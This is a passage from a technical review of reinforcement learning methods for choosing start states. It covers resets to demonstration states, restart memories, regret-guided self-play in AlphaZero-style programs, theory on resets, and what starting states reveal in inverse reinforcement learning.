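An expert's demonstration only approximates the states an optimal policy visits. Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, tested the ideal case, where episodes start in states sampled from an optimal policy's own visits. In their simulated task, a gripper moves a mug to one of four coasters. One learner started its episodes from D, and the other started from the optimal policy's states. Both were evaluated from D. The second learner improved faster, and its final performance was nearly 18% higher.

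This result agrees with Kakade and Langford's bound, which is tightest when the reset distribution μ matches the distribution of states the optimal policy visits. But it comes from a single task, in which starting close to the goal makes a rare reward easier to find. The stacking results show that the same kind of start can also lower the final success rate.

To give a robot such starts when nobody resets the scene, Sharma and colleagues then trained a second policy solely to return the scene to states like those in the demonstrations. Its reward came from a classifier trained to distinguish demonstration states from the states the second policy reached. On a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole with a robot arm, the main policy reached a 40% success rate over five runs. Four other methods that trained with almost no outside resets never succeeded, including one whose second policy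 returned the scene to its ordinary start. A learner with a conventional reset every few hundred steps reached 100%, so demonstration-like starts made up for only part of the missing resets.

### When the learner can't use the recorded state

The people who stacked blocks in virtual reality worked in the robot's own simulator, so their recordings contained only states that were physically possible there. A recording of a human body may contain states that are impossible for the simulated character, because sensors and cameras introduce errors and the person's limbs differ in length and weight from the character's.

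*SFV* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) used video clips from YouTube instead of motion capture. Software estimated the person's pose separately in each frame, so the reconstructed motion jittered. A small jump between two frames looks like a very high joint speed, and a character that starts at that speed has to spend the episode recovering from an error in the data. Processing the clips removed much of the jitter, but not all.

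Their solution, *adaptive state initialization*, learns the start distribution along with the policy. It places ten bell-shaped distributions at evenly spaced moments of the motion, each centred at first on the recorded state. An episode begins by picking one of the ten moments at random and drawing a state from its distribution. Training then shifts the centres and widths in the direction given, on average, by

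∇ log μ(s₀) · Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

Here s₀ is the starting state, rₜ is the reward at step t, and ∇ describes how the log-probability of that start changes with the centres and widths. Starts that lead to high returns become more likely. This works like a policy gradient, except that it improves the choice of starting state and applies only once per episode.

Two things keep the starts from drifting toward trivially easy states. The ten moments stay fixed and equally likely, so no part of the motion drops out. The reward still depends on matching the recording, so a character that starts far from the recorded pose earns little.

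| Motion | Fixed start | Recorded states | Adaptive starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.086 | 0.602 | 0.741 |
| Cartwheel | 0.362 | 0.738 | 0.824 |
| Front flip | 0.435 | 0.658 | 0.708 |
| Handspring | 0.358 | 0.464 | 0.696 |

Each score is an average over three runs, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Starting from recorded states scored higher than the fixed start on every motion. The gap was much larger than in *DeepMimic*, though the clips differ and the scores are not directly comparable. Adaptive starts did better still, but they could not always make up for a poor target. When Peng and colleagues skipped the step that cleans up the estimated poses, the front flip scored 0.403 with adaptive starts and 0.404 with recorded ones. Adaptive starts still led on the handspring, with 0.631 against 0.391.

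Errors in a demonstration matter more when the character is holding something. *InterMimic* (Xu, Ling and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated people to handle objects by imitating motion-capture data in which hands often float slightly away from what they carry. If an episode begins in such a frame, the object drops as soon as the physics simulation starts, and the attempt fails whatever the character does.

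Faulty frames can leave part of a motion with no training. Episodes in *InterMimic* last at most 300 frames, or ten seconds. If a faulty stretch is longer than that, episodes that start inside it fail at once, and those that start earlier run out of time before they get past it. Some systems start more episodes where the policy fails most. With faulty data, this makes the problem worse because it sends the learner back to the faulty frames.

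Xu and colleagues responded with a buffer of starting states, drawn from both the recordings and the learner's own simulated attempts. When an attempt earns enough reward, its states can enter the buffer, and older or poorer ones leave. The physics engine has already settled the contacts between hand and object in these simulated states, so an episode can continue from them. On recordings of one person handling a yoga mat, the policy followed the motion for about 18% longer with the buffer than without it, and the average error in the object's position fell from 10.2 to 9.2 centimetres.

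That is a modest gain on one kind of object, and the buffer did not make every recording usable. Some motion-capture clips showed a hand flipped the wrong way round, and Xu and colleagues left these out when they trained their final policy. They also had to drop the reset when they transferred the skills to a simulated humanoid robot, because its body could not take up the first recorded pose. Instead, the robot spent the first 15 frames learning to stand and move toward that pose.

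In December 2025, Chen, Huang and colleagues went further in *Learning to Control Physically-simulated 3D Characters via Generating and Mimicking 2D Motions*, learning from the positions of joints in 2D video. These positions lack depth, so they provide no complete state to return to. The system keeps a separate buffer for each video frame, initially filled with rough guesses at the pose. During training, a value-estimating network scores the states the character reaches, and the buffer keeps those with high scores. Episodes begin more often from states with higher scores. The demonstration then determines only the moment at which an episode starts, and the state comes from the learner's own attempts.

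Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with pictures of implausible poses turning into feasible ones, but report no numbers for this component alone. Their whole system tracked 91% of a set of football-dribbling clips, compared with 48% for an adapted version of *SFV*, but the two systems differ in many ways besides their starting states.

Another approach is to repair the reference motion before training. *DeVI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference from an AI-generated video of a person using an object. It adjusts the reconstructed body to fit both the video and the object's initial position, and to make the correct hand touch the object at some point. The paper also criticizes a 2025 method for starting with the object already in the hand, which skips the difficult task of grasping it.

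### Starting more often where episodes end early

Drawing evenly from the recorded states may waste many episodes on stretches the policy has already mastered, even if every state is usable. Mehra and colleagues studied which demonstration states the policy should practice from more often. They used Lava Bridge, a simulated maze where two open areas are joined by a narrow passage with lava pits on both sides. Touching the lava ends the episode. The learner steers by applying a two-dimensional force, and it receives a reward or penalty only when it reaches the goal or a failure ends the episode.

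They define the safety of a state as the probability that an episode starting there has not ended k steps later, given the current policy. Where this probability is low, most actions lead into the lava and only a few get through. The policy is likely to need more attempts to find those few, and any route to the goal may depend on them. Estimating safety properly would take many trial runs from every state, and the answer would change as the policy improved. Mehra and colleagues therefore use a number that training produces anyway, the length of the episode. After each episode, the demonstration state s from which it began receives the weight

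w(s) = max( (H − L)/H, δ )

where L is the number of steps the episode lasted, H is the maximum allowed, and δ is a minimum that keeps every state in use. With H = 500, an episode that ends in the lava after 25 steps gives its starting state a weight of 0.95. An episode of 250 steps gives 0.5, and one that survives to the limit gives only δ.

Each episode starts in a state drawn from the demonstration with probability proportional to its weight. All weights begin at 1, so the first starts are spread evenly over the demonstration. When a state's weight changes, the weights of similar states change in the same direction by a smaller amount, so the learner doesn't have to test every state separately. Weights fall where the policy learns to survive and stay high where it keeps dying, which should be in and around the passage in this maze. If the policy later forgets how to handle a stretch, episodes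 that start there become shorter and the weights there rise again.

The formula does not account for why an episode ended. If reaching the goal also ends the episode, a quick success counts the same as a quick death, so states close to the goal would look dangerous. Anyone using the rule for another task would need to separate the two cases.

Mehra and colleagues ran each method 25 times, with a limit of 300,000 training steps. A standard algorithm with ordinary starts failed to reach the goal within that limit. Policies that only copied the expert also failed, even with 7,500 recorded steps. The new method started episodes from only 150 demonstration states, about one crossing's worth. It matched or beat two other methods that combine demonstrations with trial and error, even when those had 15 times as much expert data.

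One of those two, jump-start reinforcement learning, lets a policy trained on the demonstrations play the first part of each episode and then hands over to the learner. The handover point moves back toward the ordinary start as training proceeds. This resembles a start distribution that can only move earlier, so the method can't return the learner to a later stretch that the learner has since forgotten.

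The most informative comparison keeps the demonstration and changes only how often each state is used as a start. Sampling all states equally often, as in *DeepMimic*, was far slower than the episode-length method and did not produce a good policy within the budget. The same was true of a scheme that started near the goal and gradually spread out. A third scheme calculated each state's safety once, by running a random policy for four steps, and never updated it. At first it learned even faster than the episode-length method, because its weights suited an untrained policy. Later its policies became worse at coping with unfamiliar starting positions, because the fixed weights no longer matched the places where the policy was weak.

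All of this comes from one maze, built around the kind of narrow, deadly passage that the method is designed to find. In other tasks, episode length may carry no information. In the block-stacking task, for example, the learner has a fixed number of steps, and a toppled tower does not end the attempt.

A short episode can also mean that no policy could have succeeded from that start. In Lava Bridge the expert reached the goal from every recorded state, so an early death there shows that the policy lacks skill. With the faulty recordings in *InterMimic*, the same rule would keep returning the learner to frames in which the object is bound to fall. The rule also chooses only among states the expert visited, so it can add practice at dangerous places the expert passed through but never starts an episode in those the expert avoided.

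## What happens when learners restart from their own past states?

When there is no expert to record, a learner can start from states it reached in its own earlier attempts, as the simulated racing drone did. A long training run passes through millions of states, so the trainer needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Working backwards from the goal

Some tasks are much easier to undo than to do. A robot arm that moves at random may well pull a ring off a peg, but it will almost never put one on. Florensa, Held and colleagues used this in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Robotic Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method needs a single state in which the task is complete. Training begins close to that state, and the starting states move farther from it as the policy improves.

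The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the value of a starting state, ignoring discounting, is the probability of reaching the goal from there. Each round of training has four steps.

1. From the current starts, take random actions for 50 steps at a time, and collect the states along the way until there are 10,000.
2. Pick 200 of these states at random, and add 100 starts from earlier rounds so that the policy does not forget them.
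3. Train the policy from these starts.
4. Keep a start for the next round only if the policy's success rate from it was between 0.1 and 0.9.

Below 0.1 the policy gets almost no reward to learn from, and above 0.9 it has little left to learn. The new starts come from random actions rather than small random changes to the joint angles, because those changes can put the arm inside another object.

Florensa and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with seven joints, which had to slide a ring onto a tight-fitting peg in one task and insert and turn a key in the other. The test starts were up to 40 centimetres from the goal. When training drew its starts evenly from that same region, the final success rate was only about 10% for the ring and 2% for the key, because most starts were too hard to bring any reward. The key task's rate was this low even though the key was already somewhere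 in the hole in more than a fifth of the test starts. The reverse curriculum did considerably better on both tasks with the same learning algorithm. Without the rule in step 4, it learned more slowly, because more of the new starts brought no reward.

The method assumes that random actions can carry the system from the goal to the real starting states and back, which rules out tasks with irreversible steps, such as breaking a glass. The starting states it generates also spread in every direction, so they may take a long time to reach a real starting state that is far away. A method of this kind did poorly in the Lava Bridge maze.

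### A memory of visited states

A task such as running as fast as possible has no final state to work back from. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) instead kept a *restart memory* of states the learner had already visited and tried three ways of choosing starting states from it.

- *Uniform restart* keeps the 20,000 most recent states and picks each with equal probability.
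- *Prioritised restart* favours states where the value estimate was most wrong one step later. The error is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and s′ the next state, and the probability of choosing s is proportional to |δ|^0.4, apart from a small constant that keeps every state in play.
- *Episodic restart* keeps only the episodes with the highest total reward and starts from states within them.

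Only 10% of training steps came from restarts, and the rest came from episodes that began at the task's own starts, D. In the first two versions, a restarted episode lasted 10 steps and an ordinary one up to 1,000, so there were about eleven restarts for every full-length ordinary episode, and most episodes began from the memory. Ten steps can be enough because the value estimate stands in for the reward that would have followed.

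Both versions outperformed ordinary PPO, slightly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a plane, and by a large margin on Humanoid, a three-dimensional body that can fall over. Prioritised restart did slightly better than uniform restart on HalfCheetah and worse on Humanoid, and a further informal comparison did not settle which is better. With five runs of each method, these results give little reason to prefer surprising states to recent ones.

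Episodic restart had its clearest success on a task where an arm must throw a ball into a goal area and gets a positive reward only for a hit. With the memory, all 42 runs learned to hit the target in just under half of their test throws. Without it, 80% of runs learned nothing useful. However, Tavakoli and colleagues counted only the roughly 10% of runs that had hit the target by chance in the first 50,000 steps. The experiment therefore shows that the memory helps a learner improve after a lucky hit, but it doesn't show that the memory makes a lucky hit more likely.

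Favouring high-scoring episodes can also narrow training. If the goal changes from episode to episode, episodes with easy goals score higher, so their states fill the memory and the learner practises those goals even more. Tavakoli and colleagues prevented this by limiting how many restarted episodes the memory could hold for each original episode. They also warn that new starting states can change which policy is best within a limited policy class, which is partly why they kept D in the mixture.

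### Starting self-play in the middle of a game

Restarts are easy in board games because a program can set up any stored position. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates the value of a position and the probability of each move. A tree search uses these estimates to look ahead and find a better move than the network would alone. The network then trains to match the search's move probabilities and predict the result of the game.

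Every AlphaZero training game begins from the normal starting position, and the program samples its moves at random only near the beginning. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, argue that this leaves later positions poorly explored. Each full game also yields only one result to learn from, which is wasteful. Their method, *Go-Exploit*, starts some games from the normal position and the rest from positions drawn uniformly at random from an archive. They tried four versions, varying whether the archive held positions from actual games or positions the search had considered, and how long it kept them.

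They trained 30 copies of each program and played them against each other.

| Game and stage of training | Win rate of the four Go-Exploit versions against AlphaZero |
|---|---|
| Connect Four, halfway | 48–58% |
| Connect Four, end | 59–64% |
| 9×9 Go, one third of the way | 75–80% |
| 9×9 Go, end | 64–67% |

Go-Exploit also predicted results more accurately than AlphaZero in games that began from the normal starting position, even though AlphaZero had trained only on such games. In 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit's average squared error was between 0.21 and 0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero. One likely reason is that Go-Exploit saw many more different positions late in the game. Another is that games that begin partway through are shorter, so the same amount of play produced about twice as many results. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

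Go-Exploit's advantage over AlphaZero was mostly in learning speed. In 9×9 Go, its lead shrank as training went on, and by the end both programs had similar win rates against a fixed outside opponent. In Connect Four, AlphaZero could reach Go-Exploit's final level with different settings, but took longer.

### Returning to misjudged positions

In February 2026, Tsai, Chen and colleagues proposed an explanation for the shrinking lead in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*. Early in training the program misjudges most positions, so a random choice from the archive is usually worth practising. Later it has mastered most of them, and random restarts spend games on positions that have little left to teach. Their method looks for positions where the program's evaluation differed most from the result. The *regret* of the position at move t is

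R(sₜ) = 1/(T − t) · Σᵢ (Vᵢ − z)²

where z is the result, T is the end of the game, Vᵢ is the value the search gave to the move it chose at move i, and the sum runs from t to T. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a program that rates its chances at 0.5 for the rest of a game it then loses has a regret of about 2.25.

After each game, an extra output of the network ranks all the positions that occurred in the game or in the search. The top-ranked position enters a buffer of 100 if its regret is higher than the lowest in the buffer. Half of all games start from a position in the buffer, chosen with probability proportional to the tenth power of its regret, so a position with twice the regret of another is about 1,000 times as likely to be chosen. When a game restarts from a position, its stored regret becomes the average of the old and new values, so positions drop out of use as the program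 learns to evaluate them.

The table shows how strong Go-Exploit and the regret-guided method were at the end of training. *Elo* is a rating scale on which a lead of 76 points means an expected score of about 61%. The outside opponents were KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, and established programs for Othello and Hex.

| Game | Go-Exploit, Elo relative to AlphaZero | Regret-guided, Elo relative to AlphaZero | AlphaZero's win rate against outside program | Go-Exploit's win rate | Regret-guided win rate |
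|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | −20 | +76 | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10×10 Othello | +20 | +70 | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11×11 Hex | −38 | +84 | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

Random restarts from the archive gave the program a lower Elo than ordinary AlphaZero in two of the three games. Against outside programs, however, Go-Exploit did better than AlphaZero in Go and Hex, and the difference in Othello was too small to mean much. Tsai and colleagues measured Elo against an earlier AlphaZero model from the same project, so Elo and the results against outside programs measure different things. Varied starts may help most against opponents with an unfamiliar style, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

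The methods differed most clearly when training continued from an already strong program, which won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. After another 40 rounds of training, it won 70.2% with ordinary starts, 69.2% with Go-Exploit and 78.2% with regret-guided starts, each with a margin of error under three points.

These results call for some caution. Tsai and colleagues ran each experiment only twice. They gave every method the same number of training positions, but a round of regret-guided training took 25% longer with the small network used for the table and about 3% longer with the larger one. The average regret of a position fell between entering and leaving the buffer, from 0.66 to 0.30 in Go and from 0.85 to 0.66 in Hex, which they take as evidence that the program corrects its mistakes. Some of that fall would probably occur without any learning, because a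 position can enter the buffer after one unusually misjudged game.

### A chess recipe from 2026

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026), Braun described a less extreme priority rule. Braun trained a chess program from scratch in 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics cards, for $43.20 in rental fees. About half of its 3.25 million games began after up to eight random legal half-moves (single turns by one player). The rest began from archived positions, where the program had to try a promising move that wasn't played in the original game.

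A position qualified for the archive only if it met three conditions:

- at least 15 half-moves remained in the original game;
- the search value was between −0.8 and 0.8, so neither side had clearly won;
- two or three moves took up 85% of the search's attention, which suggests a real choice.

The program drew 30% of restarts evenly from the archive. For the rest, it weighted each position by the square root of how much search had corrected the network's value estimate. A correction four times as large made a position only twice as likely, so no single position could dominate.

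With 100,000 search steps per move, the finished program reached a rating of 3,251 on a benchmark scale based on the chess engine Stockfish 13. This shows that an efficient system can include restarts, but Braun did not measure how much they contributed, so it is unclear whether they made the program stronger.

In an earlier version of the system, Braun excluded the last part of long games from the main training examples, so that noisy positions from very long endings would not dominate them, and also reduced the search there. The program then often failed to win from winning positions, and at the worst point about 30% of games reached the length limit. These unfinished games received unreliable results, which made the next round of training worse. The program recovered after Braun restored the endgame positions and made several other changes at about the same time. Braun's rule selected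 training examples rather than starting states, but an archive that leaves out decided positions could have a similar effect if every game started from it.

### What returning to a state can buy

In the experiments, restarts mostly made learning faster. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) asked whether restarts also make some problems learnable that otherwise might not be. They studied local access, where the learner can return only to states it has already visited, in problems with far too many states to list.

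The learner starts with a set of candidate functions, each of which assigns a value to every action in every state. The main assumption, *realizability*, is that this set contains Q⋆, the true action values of the best policy. To find Q⋆, the learner can check whether a candidate is consistent from one step to the next. An action's value should equal the reward plus the value of the best next action, averaged over the possible outcomes.

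Chance makes this check difficult. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, and a candidate correctly values the action at 0.5. The squared error from a single attempt is always 0.25. The size of this spurious error depends on the candidate's values for the next states, so it can make a wrong candidate look better than the right one. A learner that can reset repeats the action from the same state and averages the outcomes. After 100 repetitions, the average is close to 0.5 and the expected squared error falls to 0.0025.

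Methods without resets can also correct for chance, but the guarantees known in 2024 required a much stronger assumption, called *completeness*. Under completeness, adding one step of reward to the best following value estimated by any candidate must give another function in the set. Enlarging the set can break completeness, but it can only help with realizability.

The second assumption concerns the task. *Coverability* is

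C = maxₕ min_μ max [ dₕ(s, a; π) / μ(s, a) ]

where dₕ(s, a; π) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and the inner maximum runs over all policies, states and actions. The mismatch coefficient measures how well a given reset distribution covers one good policy. Coverability asks whether any distribution could cover every policy at once, and the learner does not need to know which one. For the room with five squares and three actions per square, C is at most 15, because an even distribution gives each combination a probability of 1/15.

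Mhammedi and colleagues proved that if both assumptions hold, a learner with local access can find a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with C and with the accuracy required. This result covers the *exogenous block* problem, which earlier methods had not solved. In this problem, a few underlying situations determine what matters, but the learner's observations also contain irrelevant changes. For example, a robot might cross the five-square room while people walk past its camera. It may never see the same image twice, but C is still at most 15.

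The algorithm behind this theorem needs few episodes but an impractical amount of computation. Mhammedi and colleagues also give a more practical algorithm that needs stronger assumptions. One distribution must cover the possible results of taking any one action in any state. The candidates must also include the value function of every policy or, if the best action in the task is clearly better than the others, the value function of the best policy.

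These theorems don't explain the results in board games. In Go, a move from a given position always leads to the same new position, so there is no randomness to average out. The benefits there must come from something else, such as more varied positions and shorter games. The theorems also don't show that any of the simple archives above would succeed on a hard problem. Mhammedi and colleagues describe choosing the states as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a learner has to explore before it can tell which states are worth exploring from.

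### Positions that self-play does not reach

An archive holds only states the learner has visited or, in some versions, considered during search. A priority rule then selects among these states, and it can pass over ones the learner misjudges. Regret, for instance, measures the gap between the program's evaluation of a position and the result of a game against itself. If both sides misjudge the position in the same way, both may miss the move that would expose the error, and the result can match the evaluation. Regret is then low, so the position gets low priority. Opponents who don't share the error can still exploit it, as attackers have done against superhuman Go programs.

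In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when people supply positions that AlphaZero is unlikely to meet when it plays against itself. They collected chess puzzles designed to mislead computers. Many came from two positions by the physicist Roger Penrose and variations on them. In the best-known position, Black has far more material, but the pieces are so locked in that neither side can make progress and the game is a draw.

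AlphaZero trained in the ordinary way judged 3.64% of this set correctly and solved 11.76% of a second set of puzzles, which required a sequence of moves. Zahavy and colleagues then trained a version that began half its games from the normal starting position and half from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. It judged 96.23% of the first set correctly and solved 76.47% of the second. When they added starts from partway through the solutions, the second figure rose to 88.23%, and choosing moves more randomly during training raised it to 94.11%.

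So the program could learn these positions, but ordinary self-play had not given it the practice. The gain carried over only to similar positions. In one test, the program trained on 36 randomly chosen positions from the first set and judged 88.24% of the other 17 correctly. In another, Zahavy and colleagues removed one of Penrose's positions and all its variations from training. The program then judged only 11.76% of the removed positions correctly, although it had practised on 36 others of the same general kind. Zahavy and colleagues did not report whether starting from puzzles made the program stronger or weaker in ordinary games.

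## What do demonstrations leave unknown about a reward?

The rules of chess determine who has won, so AlphaZero can be trained on that result. Many tasks have no written rule for success, and the trainer has only recordings of an expert. With inverse reinforcement learning, the trainer tries to infer the reward from those recordings, but many different rewards usually fit them. Where the demonstrations began partly determines which of these rewards the trainer can rule out.

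*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a demonstration as a choice among all the routes the person could have taken. If the person always picks the best route, the chosen route must earn at least as much reward as every other route from the same start. A demonstration from a different start constrains the reward differently because the alternatives are different.

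### One hazard, three starts

Suppose a robot has to cross a floor to its dock and receives a reward of −1 for each step. One square is a hazard, such as a puddle, and touching it adds an extra penalty p, at most once per episode. There is no discounting. The observer knows the map and the step reward but not p.

| Start | Shortest route around the hazard | Shortest route through it | Expert's choice | Penalties that fit |
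|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 steps | 10 steps | Around | Any |
| B | 6 steps | 4 steps | Around | 2 or more |
| C | 14 steps | 4 steps | Not recorded | – |

From A, the expert's route never comes near the puddle, so it is consistent with any puddle penalty p. It is also consistent with a bonus of up to 6 for touching the puddle, because going there takes 6 extra steps. From B, the direct route crosses the puddle and has a total penalty of 4 + p. The expert instead takes a detour that is 2 steps longer, so p must be at least 2.

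From C, the detour adds 10 steps, so the robot should cross the hazard if p is below 10 and go around if p is above 10. The recordings from A and B fit both cases. If an algorithm settles on p = 3, the robot will cross. If p is actually 50, its total penalty will be 54 instead of 14. Going around when p is actually 3 is a smaller mistake here, with a total penalty of 14 instead of 7.

A thousand more recordings of the same expert starting from B would leave the range unchanged. Resetting the learner to states from the recordings would not narrow it either, because that adds practice but no evidence about p. One recording starting from C would show whether the penalty is above or below 10, and another from a start where the detour takes 6 extra steps would split the remaining range again.

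Real people are less consistent, and their lapses give information about the penalty p. In the probabilistic version of Jeon and colleagues' model, at its simplest setting and counting only the two shortest routes, the odds that a person at B crosses the hazard instead of going around are e^−(p−2). The person crosses in 12% of attempts if p is 4, about one in 3,000 if p is 10, and about one in 66 million if p is 20. A few hundred recordings from B could therefore distinguish a penalty of 4 from one of 10, but not 10 from 20. Recordings from C could easily distinguish 10 from 20, because the same person would cross half the time if p were 10 and almost never if it were 20.

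All of this assumes the observer has the right map. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of constraints the observer left out. If a locked gate missing from the map caused the detour from B, the observer would mistake the gate for a penalty of at least 2.

### What no starting state can settle

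The grid example was easy because only one number in the reward function was unknown. Usually the whole function is unknown, and some of the ambiguity remains no matter where the expert starts.

Some of what demonstrations leave unknown about a reward is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an expert behaves the same if all rewards double, or if the reward in every state rises by the same amount. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* adds that a constant bonus is harmless only if the policy can't affect how long an episode lasts. In the grid, a bonus of 1 per step would cancel the step penalty, and the robot would have no reason to hurry.

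A subtler ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*, which shifts reward between time steps. In the five-square room with γ = 0.9, we could give the robot an extra 0.9 for stepping onto the lamp square and take away 1 at the next step. Discounted by one step, the loss is worth 0.9, so it cancels the gain. In an episode that begins at the lamp, the robot loses the extra 1 whatever it does. The best policy therefore stays the same from every start, so demonstrations can't reveal the change, whichever starting states we choose.

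Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom it leaves. They assume an *entropy-regularized* expert, who maximizes reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping choices varied. Such an expert takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. For any policy π of this kind, and any function v that assigns a value to each state, exactly one reward makes π the best policy and v its value function:

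r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′|s, a) · v(s′)

Here P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. An observer who knows π perfectly can still choose v freely. With three actions in each of the room's five squares, the reward is 15 numbers. The policy puts 10 independent constraints on them, which leaves 5 free, one for each square.

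Starting states determine part of what demonstrations leave unknown about a reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed start distribution and fixed dynamics (the rules for what each action leads to), an entropy-regularized expert's behaviour does not change under potential shaping, reward changes in places the expert never visits, or a combination of the two. New starting states can take the expert to new places, where its behaviour can reveal more about the reward. The ambiguity from shaping remains however rich the data are, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses, unless the observer has further information about the reward or sees the expert under other conditions.

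Cao and colleagues did find a setting where a single starting state is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. The expert works to a fixed deadline, the reward for each action stays the same throughout, and the observer knows the reward at the end. The expert's policy changes as the deadline approaches, which supplies the missing information. The expert must also be able to reach every state from that start, because its behaviour gives no information about states it can never enter. In the five-square room, with fully predictable moves, a deadline of four steps would be enough if the robot could also wait at the door.

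### New starts are safer than new dynamics

An observer often needs only a reward that leads to good behaviour where the robot will work, even if it isn't the true reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when the remaining ambiguity matters. They studied three standard models of an expert: always optimal, entropy-regularized, and *Boltzmann-rational*. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses an action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value under the best policy.

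If the robot will work under the same dynamics and discount factor as the demonstrations, the ambiguity does little harm. For the two noisy experts, every reward that fits the demonstrations ranks all policies in the same order. For an optimal expert who shows every optimal action in every state, all fitting rewards have the same best policies but may rank the others differently. Skalse and Abate also show that if two rewards agree on the ranking of all policies under one start distribution, they agree under any other.

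These theorems assume that the observer knows what the expert does in every state and that the starts can lead to every state, so they don't show that the robot is safe at start C. In the grid, an optimal expert recorded from A and B never shows what to do at C. A noisy expert would eventually reach C, but recording this could take a very large number of attempts. Even from A, with p = 4, the noisy expert would touch the hazard only about once in 22,000 attempts.

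A change of dynamics is worse, because even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy doesn't protect against it. Suppose the inferred reward attaches the extra 0.9 in the five-square room to the action "forward" on the rug, because that action leads to the lamp. If someone rearranges the room so that "forward" leads back to the door, the robot can collect 0.9 again and again without reaching the lamp, where the extra reward would be cancelled.

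Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are possible after any change of dynamics, even a slight change in a single state. They measure how differently two rewards rank policies, and once the dynamics change, rewards that fit the demonstrations can be as far apart as this measure allows. A slight change can matter this much because very large rewards may cancel under the old dynamics but not under the new ones. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, one with a reward of 1,000 and the other with −1,000, the average reward is zero. If the probabilities shift to 51% and 49%, the average becomes 20. Skalse and Abate prove the same for a change of discount factor, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next.

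These statements describe the worst reward that fits the demonstrations, and an algorithm may well choose a better one. Even a policy trained on a correct reward can still pursue a wrong goal.

### Watching the expert in several environments

If too many rewards fit an expert's behaviour in one environment, the observer can watch the same expert in others. Amin and Singh first considered an observer who can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of d states and who sees what an optimal expert does in every state. This observer can recover the reward to within ε, except for its scale and an added constant, using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε). This fails only when the expert has no preferences, because its behaviour could then match any reward.

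1. Put the states in pairs and let the expert either stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst.
2. For every remaining state, offer a choice between staying there for ever and a lottery between the best state and the worst.
3. Adjust the odds of each lottery by repeated halving until the expert is almost indifferent. The odds then give the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

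For 100 states and an error of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments. But few observers can move an expert between arbitrary states, so Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had none. The observer saw the expert's choice in every square, which is as informative as demonstrations from every start. Even so, the best result from a single maze had an error of more than 5 in at least one square, on average. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible, the error was 0.27. With randomly generated mazes, it was 0.97 at best.

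Cao and colleagues showed that observing an entropy-regularized expert in two environments can be enough to determine its reward up to a constant. The observer must know the dynamics and both policies exactly, and the environments must differ enough that adding a constant is the only shaping that leaves both policies unchanged. Observing two experts with the same reward but different discount factors can also work. For an expert with γ = 0.5, the 0.9 gained at the lamp outweighs the loss of 1 a step later, which is discounted to 0.5. If that expert doesn't favor the lamp, the observer can rule out the extra rewards.

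In practice, an observer has a limited number of recordings and so knows the experts' policies only approximately. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where this can lead to a badly wrong reward, even though the two environments observed meet the formal condition for recovering the true one. One expert acts in each environment, and both prefer state 1 to state 0, but their actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in the other. An observer could infer the opposite of the true reward and both experts would still look nearly optimal, because neither could do much to control their state. In a third environment, where actions matter, a policy trained on the inferred reward falls short by about 4.8, on a scale where staying in state 1 forever earns 10.

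They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ between the two environments, which is zero when some shaping other than a constant would go unnoticed in both. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε / (c · sin²(θ/2))

where c depends on the task. An angle of 10 degrees makes this limit about 66 times as large as an angle of 90 degrees. They tested the idea in a simulated grid with experts who faced north and east winds. The stronger the winds, the larger the angle and the better the inferred reward worked in a south wind.

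The starting states affect the limit through c, which shrinks with the square of the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. Halving that share makes the limit four times as large. The share stays above zero if every state has some chance of being a start. The mismatch coefficient also depends on coverage, but here the coverage is that of the expert's episodes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the limit tends to be very large in any case, so it indicates what helps but doesn't predict the actual loss.

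Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward inferred from one expert transfers approximately to environments with similar dynamics. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's negative result, which relies on huge rewards that cancel out, because the new proof limits how large the rewards can be.

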